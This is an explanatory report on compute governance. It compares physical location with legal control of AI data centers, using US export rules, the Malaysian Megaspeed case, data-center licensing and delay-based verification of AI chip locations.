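# Physical Location versus Legal Control of Compute in AI Oversight

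## Who has power over an AI data center: host country, operator, customer, parent company and chip maker

Governments that want to oversee advanced AI often do so through compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models and comes mostly from specialised chips in data centers. The usual reason, given in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), is that officials can observe, measure and restrict hardware more easily than data or algorithms. To do this, a government may need the hardware on its own soil, or it may need authority over the company that controls the hardware. The distinction hardly matters when an American company runs its own chips in Ohio, but it becomes important when the host country, where the data center stands, differs from the home country of either the company that owns the chips or the company that rents them.

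### Why a training run needs a site

A developer trains a model by running data through a network of adjustable numbers, measuring the error in the output, and changing all the numbers slightly to reduce it. The developer repeats this cycle many times. The size of a training run is the number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, that it uses. The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) cites the Act as an early case of regulation by compute.

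Rough arithmetic gives a sense of that number. An Nvidia H100, the most powerful AI chip on the market in 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run cluster gets perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, a single chip would need almost 800 years, and ten thousand chips would need about a month. At up to 700 watts each, ten thousand chips would draw up to 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. The chips have to exchange results at nearly every step, and a slow link leaves thousands of them idle, so developers prefer to keep a large run on one site or on sites with very fast connections. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) makes the general point that power, cooling, latency and reliability all limit where compute can go.

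The customer has much more freedom. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts from policy, research and the cloud industry, and concluded that developers elsewhere could usually send their training work to US data centers without a significant loss of performance. Distance matters more when running a finished model for users, because they notice the delay. The cluster therefore stays where the electricity is, while its customers can be almost anywhere.

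### The parties to one cluster

An AI data center often has no single owner. The building owner supplies the hall, the cooling and the grid connection. The chip owner has title to the processors and may only be a tenant in the hall. The operator runs the data center or sells cloud services from it. The customer rents the computing power and decides what runs on it. Any of these companies may have an ultimate parent company at the top of a chain of ownership. The chip maker is usually no longer involved once it has sold the hardware, but the data center will need newer chips, and the chip maker's government can forbid their sale. The host country's government has authority over the land where the data center stands.

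A large cloud company may fill most of these roles itself. In other cases, each role belongs to a different party. One example is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that became the subject of a scandal over Nvidia chips in November 2026. The Malaysian trade ministry said that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, imported its own servers and chips and used them in rented data centers (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). One of the rented halls belonged to the Malaysian group YTL, and the New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran the chips there for the Chinese company Alibaba (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

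Researchers categorize control over AI data centers differently. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wú (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, separate three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the companies whose chips power them. This scheme is sensible for assessing a country's independence, but less adequate for overseeing AI because it leaves out the customer, who trains the model. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, focus on the operator, which they define as a company that either ran a data center's operations or provided cloud services from it. Two different companies at one site can therefore both count as operators.

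### The right to make a rule and the power to enforce it

Jurisdiction is a government's legal authority over any of these parties. The *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (2018) is a standard account of it. In the Restatement, the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, sets out its understanding of the law. Richardson and colleagues apply two of the Restatement's principles to data centers.

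Territorial jurisdiction is a state's authority over things and conduct within its borders. *Territorial Principle*, a page of H2O's open legal casebook, reproduces the Restatement's section on territory, which covers persons, property and conduct. A rack of chips in Malaysia is property in Malaysia, whoever owns it. Another section recognises a state's authority over conduct abroad that has a substantial effect within its territory. In principle, this lets a country claim authority over a training run abroad because of what the resulting model does at home, though it would have to show that the effect is substantial.

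Nationality jurisdiction is a state's authority over its own citizens and companies, including what they do abroad. Richardson and colleagues call operators "jurisdictional hooks" because this authority lets a government give orders to its own companies about data centers in other countries. They estimate that US companies operate about half of the data centers outside the United States, measured by investment. Nationality jurisdiction is harder to apply to companies than to citizens because a subsidiary is legally a separate company and normally has the nationality of the country that registered it, whatever its parent's nationality. A rule meant to reach the parent therefore has to cover it explicitly.

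Both principles rest on a more basic requirement in the Restatement, that a state have a "genuine connection" to whatever it wants to regulate. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, criticizes the drafters for leaving this too vague, and asks whether a foreign payment has a genuine connection with the United States merely because it clears in dollars through an American bank. Chips raise a similar question. US export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods go to certain places, users or uses, continue to apply to an advanced chip after it has left the country and changed hands. It is open to dispute whether American design alone is enough of a connection, and the answer matters a great deal to a country with many American-designed chips.

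The Restatement also distinguishes between a state's authority to make law, to apply it through courts and tribunals, and to compel people to obey it. Under international law, a state has wide freedom to make rules about events abroad, but it may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless that state agrees or a special rule allows it. The United States can write a rule about a data center in Malaysia, but it cannot send officers there to enforce it without such permission. It can instead fine a company that has money in the United States, prosecute a manager who travels there, or cut off supplies that originate there. The strength of nationality jurisdiction therefore depends largely on how much the company stands to lose at home.

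International law also does not clearly rank the claims of two states when both are good. The previous Restatement, from 1987, held that customary international law forbids a state to use its jurisdiction unreasonably, which would at least have required courts to weigh one country's interest against another's. The Fourth Restatement reduced this to a principle for interpreting American statutes. Ryngaert agrees with the Fourth that too few states follow the practice for it to count as custom, although he thinks broader principles such as non-intervention still impose some restraint. For data centers, this supports the conclusion of Richardson and colleagues that several governments can have overlapping claims, and that whether any claim becomes actual control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between the governments.

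### A hypothetical cluster in Malaysia

Suppose a Singapore firm buys several thousand US-designed AI chips and installs them in a rented hall in Malaysia. It operates the chips itself and rents the whole cluster to a Singapore-registered subsidiary of a Chinese company. The table lists the powers that each party and government would ordinarily have, assuming normal contracts and no special treaty.

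| Party | Enter the site | Cut the power | See the workload | End the rental | Demand records | Stop future chip supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian government | Yes, if a statute allows | Yes, if a statute allows | Only through the companies | Yes, if a statute allows | Yes, from companies in Malaysia | Imports into Malaysia only |
| Building owner (Malaysia) | Yes, within the lease | Yes, within the lease | No, only power use | No, but it can end the lease | Only what the lease grants | No |
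| Chip owner and operator (Singapore) | Yes | Yes, to its own servers | In part | Yes, within the contract | Only what the contract grants | No |
| Singapore government | Only with Malaysia's consent | Only by order to the operator | Through the operator or customer | By order to either company | Yes, from both companies | Shipments through Singapore only |
| Customer (Singapore subsidiary) | No | No, but it can stop its own jobs | Yes | Yes, within the contract | Only what the contract grants | No |
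| Parent company (China) | No | No | Through the subsidiary | Through the subsidiary | Yes, from the subsidiary | No |
| Chinese government | Only with Malaysia's consent | No | Through the parent | Through the parent | Yes, from the parent | No, for US-designed chips |
| Chip maker (US) | No | No | No | No | Only what the sale contract grants | Yes, for its own chips |
| US government | Only with Malaysia's consent | No | No direct means | Only by pressure on the companies | Yes, from the chip maker; others by request or licence condition | Yes |

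Most of the parties that can stop the cluster don't know what it is doing. Malaysian officials could shut the site down in an afternoon, but an inspector would see only servers and cables, which look much the same whether the chips are training a frontier model or ranking videos. The operator can also see how busy the chips are, how much power they draw and how much data moves in and out, but a customer that rents whole servers can keep its code and data to itself. Only the customer and its parent company know fully what the cluster is running. Richardson and colleagues note that Chinese law compels Chinese companies to hand over data wherever they store it, so in theory the Chinese government is better placed than the Malaysian government to learn what runs on a cluster in Malaysia.

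A host country can have full physical power over a site and still lack the legal power to demand basic information about it, which is why the Malaysian row includes the condition "if a statute allows". *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. If the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centers, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". Malaysia had controlled the export of such chips since 2025, but not their use inside the country. The minister was considering a law that would make applicants disclose a planned facility's operator, location and number of chips.

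Singapore's powers in the table have a different weakness. Singapore can question both companies in the example, but only under its own law, and it may need evidence held in other countries. When it investigated Megaspeed, its Ministry of Home Affairs said publicly that the United States had given little help (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*). By 24 November, the two governments were working on a mechanism to help enforce the American export controls (The Star, 2026, *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). Someone who checks only where the customer is registered will find a Singapore company and won't see any link to China.

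The United States has the least control over the site but the most over the supply of chips. Refusing the next shipment doesn't affect chips already installed, which can go on training models for years, but the threat of losing supply can lead others to act. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June US agents and Singapore officials carried out a check of the company, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). In November 2026 the department put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies on its Entity List, a blacklist that restricts the supply of US technology. Malaysia's investment authority then prepared to advise every data center operator in the country not to host, lease space to or serve the listed companies. Johari had already said that local operators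 should comply with new US chip restrictions, as AsiaOne reported in *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). US officials cannot end a lease in Johor themselves, but it seems they can quite often get someone in Malaysia to do it.

### Three positions

One way to govern an AI data center is by its location. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call territorial jurisdiction the most enforceable kind and point out that every state has it, including small states without an AI developer or a large market. A host country could, for instance, require an audit before a training run begins. Other countries can also make rules based on location, such as US rules that bar chip exports to listed countries.

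Another answer is to govern the company in control, which could be the operator, the customer or the ultimate parent. Richardson and colleagues favour the operator, partly because this approach covers chips that are already abroad, which export controls mostly do not. They expect the United States would have to negotiate such claims of authority with the host countries.

The remaining position is to leave the decision to the host country, because a foreign government should not set policy for another country's infrastructure. Many governments now want something close to this. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* describes countries that insist on full operational and governance control over their clouds, and in some cases on majority local ownership. A government with legal control can still depend on others in practice. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty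 Offerings*, a survey of "sovereign" products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI, finds that they increase domestic control but often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign firms.

Few rules keep to one of these positions. An example is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, the 19 November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office. The bureau requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia but waives it if the recipient's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States. It also threatens consequences for countries that tolerate evasion.

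## The case for governing compute where it stands

Supporters of location-based oversight start from the fact that an AI chip is a physical object. It needs power and cooling wherever it stands, and the state that governs that place can send an official to look at it. A company's nationality is much easier to change than a chip's location. In the hypothetical Malaysian case, the Chinese parent company only had to register a subsidiary to become a Singapore customer, whereas moving the cluster would have meant finding another hall with several megawatts of spare power.

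### Hardware compared with data and algorithms

The idea in its present form comes largely from Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

Large clusters are detectable because they use so much power. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips at Amazon's cloud division. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage and cooling. The builder of a large site has to apply for permits and a share of the local power supply, so the host government usually learns about the site before any chips arrive. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only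 about 140 data centers of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023. There are more now, but a modest inspectorate could still cover them.

Compute is excludable, meaning whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it from the network. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s but failed.

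Compute can also be measured. An official can count a site's chips and look up their speeds to calculate the most training the site could have done. On the earlier assumptions about speed, ten thousand H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Suppose the site's only customer then announces a model that took three times as much. An inspector would at least know to ask which of three explanations applies: some of the training happened elsewhere, the operator has more chips than it declared, or the customer used less precise arithmetic, which runs faster.

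The concentrated supply chain is weaker support for governing compute by location. A few companies design and make nearly all advanced AI chips, which gives power to the countries where those companies are, wherever the chips end up. The ability to exclude others from using the chips belongs to whoever holds them, normally the operator, so excludability doesn't directly favor the host country either. Sastry and colleagues make a good case that governments should regulate hardware, but most of their argument applies about equally to a government with authority over the operator and one with authority over the territory where the chips are.

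The case for location therefore also depends on the rule that a state may not enforce its orders on another state's territory without consent. Only the host state is free to enter the building, seize the chips or order the grid company to disconnect the site, and it can do so whether or not the operator cooperates. This is a strong argument for relying on location to stop a run, but a weaker one for relying on it to find out what the run is for.

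### Hosts with no authority over the developer

Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that a host country with no authority over the developer can still intervene, because the developer's algorithms and data have to arrive at the data center before the work starts. At that point, officials could verify the developer's identity, record the run for the government, or turn away a system that breaks the rules. A country whose chips are too old for training could apply the same checks to finished models that companies want to run there.

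How many countries benefit from governing compute by location depends on where the chips are. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues surveyed 187 "cloud regions", the clusters of linked data centers from which six large American and Chinese companies sell computing power. Only 39 countries had one. The United States and China together had 49 of the 101 regions with Nvidia chips suited to AI, and only 15 other countries had the A100 or the H100, the models most useful for training. The survey counted regions rather than chips and left out private clusters and Google's own processors, so it gave only a rough picture even in 2023.

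The census is also old. In November 2026 the United States named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a high risk of chip diversion. In the census, only Singapore had any A100s, and the other four had nothing newer than a 2017 chip. The US concern about all five suggests that governments with little to inspect three years ago now have a good deal more.

However, a developer that dislikes the host country's check can take its work elsewhere. Most training can run almost as well in the United States, so a small country that demands an audit before every large run may lose the business. But moving is harder when chips are scarce. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waited months or years for large orders of compute. A developer that has secured ten thousand chips in one country will probably tolerate an audit,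 at least while chips remain hard to get.

### How a data-center licence works

Sastry and colleagues describe a prominent proposal to require a licence for access to large amounts of compute. A data-center licence applies this requirement to a site, so that nobody may run the site above a certain size, or receive chips there, without permission. The rules must specify what triggers the need for a licence, who applies for it, what officials inspect and what happens after a breach.

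The trigger can be power, the number of chips or total computing capacity. Power is the easiest to check, since a regulator can get the figure from the grid company without entering the site, but a megawatt of ordinary web servers looks the same on the meter as a megawatt of AI chips. A chip count is more specific, but a threshold based on it goes out of date with each new generation of chips. Capacity avoids both problems if the operator declares its chip models honestly.

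Capacity thresholds differ widely between two American rules. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report any cluster in a single data center that had very fast internal links and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. That is between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. The November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets its threshold at 12 million in total processing performance, the export-control measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the bit length of the operations. About 760 H100s reach it, and they draw roughly one megawatt. The BIS threshold is lower because the rule covers only compute for customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. According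 to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold also applies to the combined capacity of data centers that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between two buildings.

The operator is the natural applicant because it knows the customers and can carry out orders. But it may not own the chips or the building, so a regulator that wants to be able to seize the chips or cut the power should also have the owners of the chips and the building sign the application.

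Officials first review the chip inventory, grid contract, security plan and customer list, then visit to compare the inventory with the racks. In time, location signals from the chips may make some visits unnecessary. Norway already requires data center operators to register and provide basic details of their capabilities and workloads. Lehdonvirta and colleagues mention this as an early example of what other governments may do.

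After a breach, the host country can fine the operator, suspend the licence, disconnect the site or confiscate the hardware. A foreign government that issues a licence for the same site can mainly refuse further chips and punish companies within its reach.

Few governments have put even part of this into law. The table lists measures that contain one or more of these steps, with their status in early December 2026.

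| Measure | What triggers it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian register of data centers | Operating a data center | Law |
| US reporting of large clusters (Executive Order 14110, 2023) | More than 10²⁰ operations a second in one data center | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| US Data Center Validated End User programme (2024) | A company's own application | Law from October 2024; present status in doubt |
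| US licence for data centers that serve companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau (2026) | More than 12 million TPP for such companies | In force since 19 November 2026; open to comment until 19 January 2027 |
| Malaysian disclosure of operator, location and chip numbers | Application for a planned facility | Idea under consideration |

The Norwegian and Malaysian measures cover information, and the American licences cover the supply and transfer of chips. None of them is a licence to train a model. Sastry and colleagues cite critics who worry that stronger licensing would protect established companies from competition, concentrate power and let the industry capture its regulator. A government file on who has which chips, and where, would also be an obvious target for spies.

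### The US Data Center Validated End User programme

The United States designed a detailed site licence for data centers outside its own territory. Until October 2024, suppliers needed separate export licences to send advanced AI chips to many countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then created an alternative in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024). BIS would approve a data center company as a "validated end user", and suppliers could then ship chips to that company without applying each time. BIS already ran a similar programme for companies in India and China, but the data center version excluded China and all other arms-embargoed countries.

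Joining the programme was voluntary, so there was no size above which a company had to apply. Companies applied because approval made chip supply faster and more predictable. The Bureau of Industry and Security specified in the regulation that companies it turned down could still receive chips under ordinary licences.

Much of the application was about the site. The company had to describe the physical security, cybersecurity and monitoring at each location that would house the chips. It also had to explain which employees would have physical or network access and how much compute each planned use required. An approved company could move chips within the country only to another of its own approved locations.

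The rest was about the company and the people it dealt with. BIS wanted a list of current and potential customers, unless the law forbade disclosing it. The company also had to report any business or corporate ties to organisations on the main US blacklists, including the Entity List and the Treasury's sanctions lists. Officials then looked at its record of complying with US export controls and its relationships with American and foreign companies. A secure site in a friendly country could therefore still be unacceptable because of the company that owned it. This counts against treating location and legal control as rival methods, since officials could hardly have decided whether to trust a site without asking who ran it.

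In judging an application, US officials also considered the host country's export controls and whether the country had given assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. Under the rule's preamble, the applicant's "national government" would have to approach the Commerce and State Departments to give these assurances. This works for a Malaysian company in Malaysia, but for a Singapore company there, the preamble does not make clear which government should give them, even though only Malaysia could promise access to the building.

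The decision belonged to a committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and other agencies where appropriate, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained when it announced the programme. The committee could attach conditions to an approval, such as requiring the company to keep out people who worked for entities or countries of concern and to limit the computing power it provided to them. The company had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials. It also had to report its inventory, compute use and customers twice a year.

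The United States thus obtained by agreement several powers that a host country has by law. An American official could inspect a data center abroad because the company had agreed to inspections in exchange for chips and the host government had, in effect, vouched for the arrangement. The penalties were the weak point, because the committee could remove a company from the list and the U.S. government could pursue violations of export law, but the installed chips would keep running unless the operator or the host country switched them off.

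In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, divided the programme into a "Universal" and a "National" version. A data center operator had to own its computing capacity to get the National version, according to a US government notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*. The basic security obligations for approved companies were due to start on 15 January 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The guidelines for both versions were still in the federal regulations in August 2026, according to the copy published as CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*.

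The November 2026 rule then formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, a newsletter for investors, writes that BIS also removed the whole Data Center Validated End User framework, although elsewhere in the article he mentions only the removal of its caps. Morrison Foerster says the rule removed "most" of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Universal and National versions of the framework came from the AI Diffusion Rule and have probably gone with it. The original programme is three months older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so its repeal doesn't follow automatically, and a company that hopes to rely on it should check the current text of section 748.15 before ordering chips.

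### A host that cannot or will not inspect

A host country may have full legal power over a site and still not use it. Data centers bring investment, and a government that has spent years attracting them has little reason to search them for another country's benefit. Malaysia's trade minister first responded to the Speedmatrix reports by saying the government had no plans to investigate, as one would expect. Host governments may also lack the necessary skills. An official who can inspect a factory's wiring may not know how to check whether a cluster matches its declared inventory.

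Supporters of location-based oversight can reply that other governments can change a host's incentives. In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security lists possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export-control system. Under the Validated End User programme, the United States applied pressure earlier, by asking for the host's assurances before the chips arrived, while the host was still seeking them. Much of the work, such as counting servers and reading a power meter, doesn't require AI expertise, and a host can invite foreign inspectors for the harder parts, as countries do under some arms-control treaties.

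The reply about skill is fairly convincing, at least for inventories and security, but the reply about will is less so. A government that inspects only because it fears losing its chip supply may inspect as little as it can without losing that supply. And if the host acts because of that threat, much of the power over the site belongs to the country that supplies the chips, as the other side argues. Location would still matter because someone needs physical access to the site, but the host would be carrying out a policy made elsewhere.

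### Remote customers

The other main objection is that a government that licenses a site learns little about a customer who uses it from abroad. Sastry and colleagues accept this. They write that finding a data center does not identify the models on it, and that a government would need the owner to monitor the computers, separate AI work from everything else and report the results. They expect privacy objections.

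One answer is to put conditions on customer access in the licence, as the Validated End User programme did. Until November 2026, US export controls did not bar a foreign data center from giving remote access to customers in places to which shipping the chips required a licence, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the programme, however, BIS could make a company promise to limit such access in return for approval.

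These conditions may not have revealed much. The company reported on its customers twice a year, but a large cluster can finish a run at the EU's threshold in about a month, so a customer could have started and completed one between two reports. The reports would also have depended on what the operator could see, which is little when it rents out whole servers. Monthly reports would help with the timing but would not let the operator see more.

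The November 2026 rule leaves the operator with the same difficulty. A data center that begins to provide more than 12 million TPP to a company from an arms-embargoed country now needs a licence, even if the chips arrived lawfully years before. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or a social network shows its users. To use the exemption honestly, an operator has to know whether its customer is running a recommender or training a frontier model, but often it can't tell.

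## Tracking chips: what proof of location shows

Rules that depend on a chip's location are hard to enforce if nobody can find the chip. An exporter knows where it sent a shipment, but the chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that will use it, and any of them can divert it. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is very uncertain because researchers have to extrapolate from the schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered.

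Location verification is any method of proving where a chip is. An inspector can check it in person, the company that holds it can report its location, or the chip can send a signal that shows roughly how far away it is.

### Inventories, company statements and signals

In an on-site inventory, an inspector compares the serial numbers of the chips an operator should have with those in the racks. The inspector can check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose 500 of a site's 10,000 declared chips are missing. If the inspector asks to see 60 of the declared chips, chosen at random, the chance that all 60 are there is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. If only 100 chips are missing, the inspector needs a sample of about 300 for the same confidence. The calculation assumes that the operator can't bring chips back for the day, so the visit has to come at short notice. A foreign inspector also needs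 the host country's consent. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest adding security cameras to confirm that declared chips stay in the building.

A company attestation is a formal statement by the exporter or operator that the chips are where they should be. It is cheap and works for any chip, including old chips and those that never connect to the internet. Its weakness is that smugglers would sign false attestations. A false statement can expose a company to prosecution, but that risk matters far less to a shell company set up for one shipment than to a large cloud provider with American business.

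Signals can help locate a chip with less reliance on people. The chip could report its position using GPS, or a regulator could infer it from the networks the chip connects to. The regulator could also time a message's round trip to the chip, a method called delay-based or ping-based verification.

Jacob Feldgoise and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) assessed all of these methods, along with inspections by mail, inspections by video and inventory software. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. They still describe the limitations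 of pings as serious and recommend keeping inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

### How delay-based verification works

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from the US think tank IAPS, considered delay-based schemes the most promising. These are much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. Anyone with a transmitter can feed a chip false satellite signals, but a distant chip can't reply sooner than the speed of light allows.

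The scheme needs trusted computers at known places, called landmark servers, and a secret key inside each chip. The chip maker keeps a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't produce one. A check then goes as follows:

1. A landmark server in, say, Singapore sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
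3. The server stops the clock and uses the public key to confirm that this particular chip signed this particular number.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. If the round trip takes time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip can be no further away than *vt*/2. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a one-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 150 km away. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 100 km.

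| Round trip | Maximum distance at light speed | Maximum distance in fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 ms | 45 km | 30 km |
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km |
| 25 ms | 3,750 km | 2,500 km |
| 38 ms | 5,700 km | 3,800 km |

A cautious regulator would use the light-speed column, because a smuggler could send messages by microwave link, which is faster than fibre. The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to sign. If signing takes 2 milliseconds and the server makes no allowance for it, the maximum distance comes out 300 km too large. The server can subtract the usual signing time, but then a smuggler who found a way to sign faster could make a chip look closer than it is.

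Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a challenge sent from a server in Singapore to a chip in Shanghai, plus the chip's signed reply, must travel about 7,600 km in total. That takes at least 25 milliseconds at the speed of light and about 38 in fibre. If the server receives a valid signature after 2 milliseconds, the chip that signed it is not in Shanghai. A smuggler couldn't get around this by having a computer in Singapore forward the challenge to China, because the signal would still have to travel to Shanghai and back.

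A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. A chip in Shanghai might take 40 milliseconds to answer, but so might one across the road from the server if the network is congested or routes the traffic through Tokyo. An operator could also delay replies deliberately, though this would only make the chip look further away. A smuggler will probably block the challenges, so a diverted chip is more likely to stop replying than to reply slowly. The system therefore works by asking every chip for a fast reply at regular intervals and investigating those that don't give one.

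Location checks could produce many false alarms. If a regulator tracked 100,000 chips every week and 1% failed to answer because of repairs or network faults, it would have 1,000 cases to look into each week. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says that BIS, which would receive these cases, has extremely limited resources. Most faults would presumably affect whole racks or sites at once, and operators could explain them quickly, but someone would still have to contact the operators.

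Using several servers narrows down a chip's position, because the chip must lie within the maximum distance allowed by each server's ping. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not always from the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait, so a ping may not show which government has the right to enter the building. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a one-millisecond reply to a server there could come from a chip just inside China. A regulator would have to demand a faster reply or add a server nearby. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critique of chip tracking, warns that smugglers could deliberately choose such ambiguous areas.

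The method also depends on the key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem, since anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location. An ordinary computer in Singapore could then use the key from a chip in Shanghai to sign a response within a millisecond. Extracting keys from thousands of chips would probably be too much work for an ordinary smuggling ring, though perhaps not for a government. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

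### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of location verification. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill covered high-performance AI chips in two categories of the US export-control list and required them to have "chip security mechanisms" before export.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its definition of a chip security mechanism, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), includes software, firmware (the low-level code built into a device), hardware and physical measures. Periodic on-site audits or inventories qualify. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the options as inspections,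 company attestations and ping-based signals. The Act requires only one mechanism, which the Commerce Department chooses, so it could lead to worldwide pinging or to little more than extra paperwork.

The revision also lengthened the deadlines, as Rehman complains. All except the last run from the day the Act becomes law.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a basic mechanism for exported chips | 180 days | 1 year |
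| Require reports of failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Finish an assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Require stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

If the Act became law this month in its March form, the basic requirement could start as late as December 2027 and any stronger one as late as December 2030, though the department may move faster. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. Given the sampling arithmetic above, this is a defect, because an operator with enough warning can fill the gaps in its racks.

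The reporting rule suits the one-sided nature of pings. Companies would have to tell BIS if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip has *not* gone to a forbidden destination. A chip that doesn't respond would therefore need an explanation even without evidence that it was in China. However, the basic requirement applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. As worded, it doesn't seem to cover chips already abroad that stay with the same user.

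Supporters have attached the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual US defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's reaction to the plan to include the Act and two other chip bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three bills on 3 December and was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text of the defence bill, although Faisal reported that it might come within days. The mechanisms and deadlines described here are therefore from the March committee version, and anyone relying on them should compare them with the final text.

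### Whether companies can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the Act, gave MIT Technology Review a different account, which Newsroom America summarises. Foster said Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures: "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm the story.

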